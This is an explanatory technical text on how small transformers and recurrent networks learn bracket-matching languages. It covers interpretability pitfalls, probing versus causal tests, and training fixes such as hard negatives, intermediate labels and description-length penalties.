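Researchers often simplify a network's activations before trying to interpret them, for example by keeping only the few dimensions that vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified networks still behave like the originals on unfamiliar strings.

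The original networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer, trained on strings with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They were tested on predicting closing brackets at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket. They were perfect on bracket structures seen in training, nearly perfect on new structures, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

The second layer chose the relevant opening bracket by comparing vectors called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors to four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures, but its predictions differed considerably on new ones, where the original still got almost everything right. The same thing happened when they grouped similar vectors into clusters.

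The simplified networks kept broad features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. One with eight dimensions did badly on some strings 11 and 12 levels deep that the original network handled correctly. Anyone who used it to explain the original would have predicted failures that didn't occur.

Another simplification had the opposite effect, making the original network look more reliable than it was. Friedman and colleagues put all of the second layer's attention on its highest-scoring position. The simplified network matched the original on familiar and new structures but did slightly better on deeper nesting, because the change removed some of the stray attention that caused the original's mistakes.

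The researchers suggest that part of the problem comes from choosing dimensions and clusters using training strings, which may lack features that matter in other strings. Adding unfamiliar strings at this stage might help, but a simplification could still discard an important feature that accounts for little of the variation between activations.

They found similar gaps in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. The simplified versions were less faithful to the original networks on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, so a change in the data does not always expose a poor simplification.

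You can apply the same check to a bracket classifier by scoring a simplified version of the network on each test group separately. A simplification that keeps only the count can agree with the network on every ordinary string in Li and colleagues' experiment and still accept `))((` when the network rejects it.

### Information that is present but may not be used

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity, such as nesting depth, from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared what probes could predict with the effects of interfering with the network.

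In one study, two-layer transformers with one head per layer were trained to predict the next symbol in strings with 20 or more bracket types. In the second layer, each closing bracket directed almost all its attention to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues found this stack-like pattern to be uncommon. The two studies used different numbers of bracket types, depths and string lengths, so it is unclear why their networks differed.

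Probes could partly recover nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. The correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.67 on ordinary strings but fell to 0.38 on deeper strings and 0.18 on longer ones.

The researchers then removed the activation directions that the probes had used. The next table shows how some of their interventions changed accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions from their opening brackets. The first two rows are for a network with 20 bracket types, and the last two are averages over harder versions of the task.

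| Intervention | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Remove two dimensions used by the distance probe | 0.0 points |
| Remove two random dimensions | −19.7 points |
| Block attention to the relevant opening bracket | −96.7 points |
| Block attention to a random position | −1.4 points |

Removing the depth directions also made no difference on the harder tasks, but blocking attention to the relevant opening bracket reduced accuracy to about 2–5%. Guessing among the 20 to 40 bracket types would score about the same, so the networks had apparently lost all information about which type to close.

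Blocking a random attention link had little effect, which suggests that losing just any link does not damage the network. Removing random dimensions did affect the network, so it was sensitive to some changes of this size, yet removing the distance probe's dimensions had no effect.

However, these results do not prove that the networks never used depth or distance. The probes read the output of the last layer, after attention has already found the relevant opening bracket, so removing information there could come too late to affect the search.

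Sharma and colleagues also removed the directions used by the probes from the queries and keys that determine attention. Removing eight dimensions reduced the attention on the relevant bracket by 0.78 out of a possible 1. The network therefore seems to use at least some of this information to direct attention, so it would be too broad to conclude from the first intervention that depth and distance have no effect.

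The researchers also copied activations from a correct run into one where they had changed the type of an opening bracket. Copying the activations at the closing bracket had no effect before the second attention step but completely restored the correct answer after it. They note that this recovery was guaranteed, because all the remaining calculations at that position were identical to those in the correct run. The lack of recovery before that step is the informative result, because it shows that the necessary information had not yet reached the closing bracket.

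Another training run produced a network with similar accuracy that relied on attention in the first layer instead of the second. An explanation of one network may therefore not apply to a similarly accurate network trained from a different seed. These results are also specific to strings with several bracket types. With only one type, the network has no type to retrieve, so blocking the same attention link would test a different computation.

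### Which evidence supports which claim

Internal evidence can justify several kinds of claim about a network, but each needs a different test.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The network probably checks nesting on unfamiliar strings | A pattern that predicted this in other networks trained on the same task, including networks with different settings |
| Information about depth is present | A probe that reads depth accurately on new strings |
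| A head affects answers to badly ordered strings | A larger change when you disable the head than when you disable comparable parts, measured on badly ordered strings |
| A head responds to the prefix test and not just the counts | Swaps that change the answer when the prefix result changes but the counts do not |
| An explanation holds beyond ordinary data | Correct predictions about strings that other explanations would classify differently |

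You can use the earlier minimal pair, `(())()` and `())(()`, to check whether a masked two-layer network uses the prefix test. The third symbol is a closing bracket in both strings, but the running total there is 1 in the balanced string and −1 in the unbalanced one. That negative total is the unbalanced string's only violation.

The experimenter first checks that the network labels both strings correctly, then runs it on the balanced string but replaces the first layer's output at position 3 with the corresponding output from the unbalanced string. If the network follows the two-layer construction, its answer should change from "balanced" to "unbalanced", and the reverse replacement should change "unbalanced" to "balanced".

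Since the symbol at position 3 is the same in both strings, the replacement changes only what the network has computed there from the earlier brackets. The same replacement at position 6 serves as a control. Both strings have a closing bracket and a running total of zero there, so the answer should stay the same.

If the replacements at position 3 work on many pairs, including long strings with late violations, you have good evidence that the network detects violations at individual positions and uses them in its answer. You would still need behavioural tests to find out how reliably it does so. If the replacements don't work, the network may still apply the prefix test but store the result elsewhere or in several places at once, so it makes sense to replace the outputs at several positions together before rejecting the explanation.

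## Changing the training so that the shortcut fails

Once you know which shortcut a network has learned, you can change its training so that the shortcut no longer scores well. The data is the easiest thing to change, so it makes sense to start there, then try the labels, the architecture and finally the training objective.

### Adding hard negatives

A hard negative is a string outside the language that passes the simple tests a shortcut would use. For the equal-count test, `))((` is a hard negative. If the training data contains enough of these strings, a network that checks only the counts keeps making mistakes, and training keeps pushing it towards another rule.

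Hard negatives for brackets are easy to make, because you can shuffle brackets as you did for the test groups. You then have to decide how many to add. The next table starts from data like that of Li and colleagues, where half the strings are balanced and half have unequal counts. It shows the accuracy of three rules at length 20 as random hard negatives replace some of the unequal-count strings.

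| Hard negatives, as a share of all strings | Equal count | Equal count and first symbol | Equal count and both end symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 77.5% | 90.5% |

With 1% hard negatives, the equal-count test still scores 99%, which was the threshold Li and colleagues used for keeping a network. A small set of hard negatives is also easy to memorise. In a training set of 200,000 strings, 1% is only 2,000, and a network that sees them several times may store them as exceptions to its rule. Drawing new hard negatives for each pass through the data makes them harder to memorise.

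With 25% hard negatives, the equal-count test loses a quarter of its accuracy, but a rule that also checks both end symbols still scores 95.3%. A network could therefore switch from the first shortcut to the second. To prevent this, you can draw the hard negatives only from the 31,824 strings that have equal counts and the right end symbols but fail the prefix test. All three rules in the table then score 75%.

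Even with this change, a network could score 88.7% by checking the counts and applying the prefix test only to the first five symbols, because about 55% of those 31,824 strings first fail the test at the third or fifth symbol. Including equal numbers of strings for each possible position of the first violation, from the third symbol to the seventeenth, lowers that score to 81.3%.

Adding too many hard negatives can create another shortcut. If every unbalanced string had equal counts, the prefix test alone would score 100%, and the network could learn to accept `(()`. If a quarter of the data is hard negatives and another quarter is random unequal-count strings, the prefix test alone still scores 95.1%, because only about a fifth of the unequal-count strings pass it. Including more strings like `(()(`, which pass the prefix test but have unequal counts, lowers that score.

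Even well-chosen hard negatives can fail, because the network may be unable to learn the full rule. In Butoi and colleagues' task about moves around a ring, adding more of the difficult strings did not help. For brackets, a transformer with one attention layer may need a second before better data helps much.

### Changing the mixture without adding hard negatives

Sometimes you cannot get labelled strings on which the shortcut fails. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tested whether they could still influence which rule a network learned. They trained networks on Li and colleagues' bracket task, using only strings where the equal-count test and the full definition agree.

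Their method relies on the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly a solution constrains the network's weights. Start with a trained network and consider all nearby weight settings that raise its loss by less than a small amount $\epsilon$. These settings fill a volume $V(\epsilon)$. The coefficient measures how quickly the volume shrinks as the limit gets stricter:

$$\lambda = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon)}{V(\epsilon/2)}.$$

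Suppose the network has a single weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The allowed values run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving $\epsilon$ divides their range by $\sqrt{2}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If two weights each affect the loss in this way, $\lambda$ is 1. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. A low $\lambda$ therefore means that many changes to the weights barely increase the loss.

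In Bayesian learning, the probability of a solution depends on how well it fits the data and how many nearby weight settings fit about equally well. For solutions A and B with average losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ on $n$ training strings, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is approximately

$$n(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\ln n.$$

If both solutions have the same loss, the first term is zero and the solution with the lower coefficient is more probable. With 200,000 strings, a coefficient lower by 0.5 multiplies its odds by about 450. Wang and Murfet hypothesize that ordinary training agrees with these probabilities, although it does not explicitly calculate them.

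The formula also shows why hard negatives should have a stronger effect. If they raise the shortcut's average loss by only 0.01, the first term is 2,000, while a difference of 0.5 between the coefficients makes the second term about 6.

Changing the training data changes each solution's coefficient. To find out which strings had the most influence, Wang and Murfet compared three of Li and colleagues' networks that came close to correct nesting with three that followed the equal-count test. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how giving it more weight would change the coefficient in the two groups. Two kinds of string stood out:

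- "Almost nested" strings consist of a balanced string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())))`.
- "Almost equal" strings have counts that differ by two, and their running total spends at least as many steps below zero as above it. An example is `)())`.

Both rules correctly reject all these strings. The prediction was that almost nested strings would raise the coefficient of the nested solution, making that solution less likely, and that almost equal strings would do the same to the equal-count solution.

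The researchers replaced part of the unbalanced half of the data with repeated copies of one kind or the other. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, one for each combination of ten seeds and ten data orders, and tested them on equal-count strings that fail the prefix test.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on wrongly nested strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | 0.004 |
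| With almost equal strings | 0.497 |

When the training included almost nested strings, all 100 networks ended up using the equal-count test. When it included almost equal strings, more of them learned something close to correct nesting. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but the second happened for a different reason than predicted.

Wang and Murfet checked the coefficients in 15 three-layer networks. As expected, almost nested strings raised the coefficients of networks close to correct nesting and barely changed those of equal-count networks. Almost equal strings lowered the coefficients of both kinds of network, especially those close to correct nesting, when they should have raised the coefficient of the equal-count solution. Wang and Murfet suggest that their theory, which describes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes this large.

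The method is still a weak fix. After the helpful change, networks accepted half of the wrongly nested strings on average. Even the three networks that the researchers used as examples of correct nesting accepted about 9% of them.

After strings like `(())))` were added to the training data, no network came close to the right rule, although some had before. Such strings provide no evidence against the equal-count test, which correctly rejects them because their counts are unequal. They look like good hard negatives because they go wrong only at the end.

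The method also takes a lot of computation and requires trained examples of both solutions. The researchers used 20,000 samples of nearby weights for each network. Running all 1,024 strings on every sample takes about 20 million runs, compared with a million training examples for the network itself. Hard negatives take much less computation, if you can make them.

### Labelling the intermediate steps

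A single label per string doesn't show where the string went wrong. You can provide more information by training a masked transformer or a recurrent network to give an answer at every position, with a label for each position.

For brackets, the training data could label each symbol by whether the string so far is balanced. Training would then include hard negatives, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, even if no complete training string is one. For example, `))((((` has unequal counts, but its first four symbols, `))((`, are a hard negative. At length 20, 61% of strings with unequal counts have at least one such beginning.

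On data that is half balanced and half unequal-count strings, the equal-count test classifies every complete string correctly but gets only 95.8% of these per-position labels right. Adding the first-symbol check raises that to 98.7%, so training still needs ordinary hard negatives. A more informative label marks whether the running total has ever fallen below zero. The network has to carry out the prefix test to get this label right at every position.

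The main drawback is that you need to know the right intermediate steps, although the labels don't always have to describe the full state. When Liu and colleagues labelled only the bracket on top of the stack, their transformers reached 100% accuracy in-distribution. On a counter that wraps around after four steps, they reached 99.9% with labels that showed only whether the counter was at zero.

A network trained on labels alone may still use a brittle method, as Liu and colleagues' parity networks did. They apparently counted the 1s in the input instead of calculating each state from the previous state.

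The researchers then combined step-by-step output with a bias towards recent positions. In step-by-step output, the network writes down the state after each symbol and can read it when working out the next state. The bias reduces attention to distant positions and makes the network more likely to use the state it has just written. With both changes, the transformers kept perfect accuracy on parity when the share of ones changed, and on longer parity and bracket strings.

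For the bracket string `())(()`, such a network could write the running total and whether a violation has occurred:

| Symbol read | Running total | Violation so far? |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | no |
| `)` | 0 | no |
| `)` | −1 | yes |
| `(` | 0 | yes |
| `(` | 1 | yes |
| `)` | 0 | yes |

Each row depends only on the previous row and the new symbol. The final row has a total of zero and a violation, so the network should reject the string.

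A transformer that writes the steps one after another loses its main speed advantage, processing all positions at once. A mistake in one step can also affect every later step. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of error, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 37%.

### Recurrence and stacks

A recurrent network carries its state forward without writing it out, so an LSTM is a sensible first alternative for recognizing balanced brackets of one type, which takes only a counter and a record of any violation. Li and colleagues' LSTMs did better than their transformers, but both could fit the training data without learning the prefix test, so changing the architecture works best when combined with hard negatives.

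Ordinary recurrence may not be enough when there are more bracket types. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization*, Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues (2026) trained networks on strings with 30 bracket types, nested up to five deep. At each position, the network had to name the bracket that would close the most recent open one, or indicate that none was open.

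Their network carries a state from symbol to symbol and updates it five times per symbol, using the same weights each time. Most versions use attention for these updates. On a separate maze task, this design scored 61% on mazes larger than those in training, compared with 51% for five layers with separate weights and 31% for a single update.

The researchers trained the bracket networks on strings of at most 40 symbols. The test strings were longer and had a different pattern, in which one bracket stayed open while another pair opened and closed many times, as in `[()()()`. The new network kept about 80% accuracy per position up to length 100,000. LSTMs, transformers and Mamba2, a faster recurrent design, lost accuracy soon after the strings exceeded the training length. Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with four billion parameters trained on the same strings, fell to about 50% at length 20,480.

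A network can score 50% on these strings without remembering the first bracket, because half of the answers come right after a `(` and are always `)`. The other half depend on the `[` at the start of the string. If the new network always got the easy half right, an overall score of 80% means that it got only about 60% of the other half right.

The training and test strings also contained no illegal closing brackets, so the results do not show whether the network would reject strings that do. Takashiro and colleagues note that the repeated updates make the network slower than other recurrent networks, and that it is not guaranteed to work at every length.

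Another option is to give the network a stack. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) describes a hand-built network that stores its entire stack as one whole number. To add a bracket, the network multiplies the number by 3 and adds 2 for a round bracket or 1 for a square one. The remainder after dividing by 3 identifies the top bracket. To remove that bracket, the network divides the number by 3 and drops the remainder.

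For `([)]`, the stored number starts at 0. The round bracket makes it 2, and the square bracket makes it $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the top bracket is square and the next character, `)`, is illegal.

The number that represents the stack grows quickly as nesting gets deeper. The standard 64-bit format for decimal numbers can represent every stack exactly only up to 33 open brackets. Beyond that, rounding can change which bracket the network reads. Other researchers have added a separate stack to a trainable network, and Lan and colleagues note that such networks seem able to learn languages that require one. But the designer has to know in advance that the task requires a stack, and the network still has to learn to use it.

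### Penalising description length

The most expensive remedy changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on the data. The minimum description length objective adds the number of bits needed to describe the network itself:

$$\text{bits to describe the network} + \text{bits to describe the data using the network}.$$

The second part is the usual prediction loss, measured in bits. A large network can reduce this loss by memorising the data, but the memorised information increases the first part.

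Common penalties depend on the size of the weights. L1 adds up their absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares. Lan and colleagues instead store each weight as a fraction and count the bits in its numerator and denominator. In their encoding, 2/5 takes 12 bits and 1117/50,000 takes 57, even though L2 would penalise the second weight about 320 times less because it is much smaller.

The number of bits has no gradient, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm. It starts with a large population of networks, randomly changes their connections and weights, and keeps the networks with better scores. They trained the networks to predict the next symbol in balanced strings.

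Given 500 training strings with one bracket type, the search found a network with a single counter. The counter starts at 1, goes down by 1 for each opening bracket and up by 1 for each closing one, so it holds $1 - o$ when $o$ brackets are open. The next table shows the network's predictions as it reads the start of `())(()`.

| Read so far | Counter | Opening bracket next | Closing bracket next | End of string |
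|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| `(` | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| `()` | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

As with the next-symbol networks described earlier, a program using this network has to reject the string at the third symbol, where the network assigns a closing bracket a probability of zero. By the end, the counter is back at 1 and the string appears acceptable.

Lan and colleagues proved that, on balanced strings of any length, this network never allows an illegal closing bracket or lets the string end while a bracket is open. Training on only 100 strings gave a worse network, which identified the illegal symbols at 69.9% of positions. With two bracket types, the search did not find a network with a stack. The hand-built stack network had a better description-length score than the network the search returned, so the failure came from the search.

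Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found that L1 and L2 regularization and other common methods can make a correct solution unstable. For one simple formal language, the correct network was not at a minimum of the usual objectives, but it was at a minimum when the objective was description length.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* extends this test to bracket languages. The researchers put a correct network into the initial population and ran the genetic algorithm with different objectives. The table gives the final network's loss on test strings, as a percentage above the best possible loss.

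| Objective | One type, structure can change | Two types, structure can change | One type, only weights change | Two types, only weights change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| L1 | 7.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| L2 | 10.7% | 21.3% | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| Prediction loss only, with a size limit | 15.1% | 12.5% | 1.3% | 19.5% |

Description length did best in every column, but with two bracket types it also replaced the correct network with another when the structure could change. The new network took 252 fewer bits to describe (327 instead of 579), and the 500 training strings took only about 9 more, so its total description length was lower despite its worse predictions. If the 9-bit difference grew in proportion to the data, the correct network would have the lower total once there was about 29 times as much data.

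In a separate test with one bracket type, the researchers used ordinary gradient descent. It raised the test loss from 0.8% above the optimum to 1.0% above it with no penalty, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. The researchers tried only one strength for each penalty, so weaker penalties might have raised the loss less.

Each run of the genetic search used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas the gradient-descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer. Nobody had tested the method on transformers when the paper appeared in 2025.

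A more basic problem for a recogniser is that minimising description length would favour the shortcut on Li and colleagues' data, because the equal-count test fits every training string and should take fewer bits to describe than the full definition. Minimising description length helps against memorisation and needless complexity, but not against a simpler rule that fits the data equally well.

Hard negatives can make the full definition a better choice than the shortcut. Suppose the prefix test adds 100 bits to the network, and the shortcut gives the correct label of each hard negative a probability of only 1%. Each hard negative then adds about 6.6 bits to the shortcut's total description length, so 16 of them are enough to make the full definition the shorter description, though the search still has to find it.

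### Retesting after a repair

If you added equal-count unbalanced strings to the training data, the retrained network needs a different kind of test string. A test set made the same way as the added strings is now in-distribution, so a high score on it shows that the network handles such strings, but not that it has learned the prefix test.

You therefore need to withhold some kinds of string from the new training data. For example, you could train on hard negatives that first go wrong at the third, seventh, eleventh or fifteenth symbol, and test on those that first go wrong at the fifth, ninth, thirteenth or seventeenth. You should also withhold some lengths. The test should include balanced strings and strings with unequal counts, because the new training can make the network reject the former or accept the latter.

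To test the repair, researchers can train several networks on the original data and several on the repaired data, using the same seeds for both. A single success after the repair is weak evidence that it worked, since 13 of Li and colleagues' 90 three-layer transformers scored at least 90% on wrongly nested strings without any repair. If ten independently trained networks all pass, the training procedure's failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If 100 networks all pass, the upper limit falls to 3%.

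If the retest reveals another shortcut, you can expand the training data with strings on which that shortcut fails. The network will then have trained on that kind of string, so the next retest has to use a different kind that was withheld from training.
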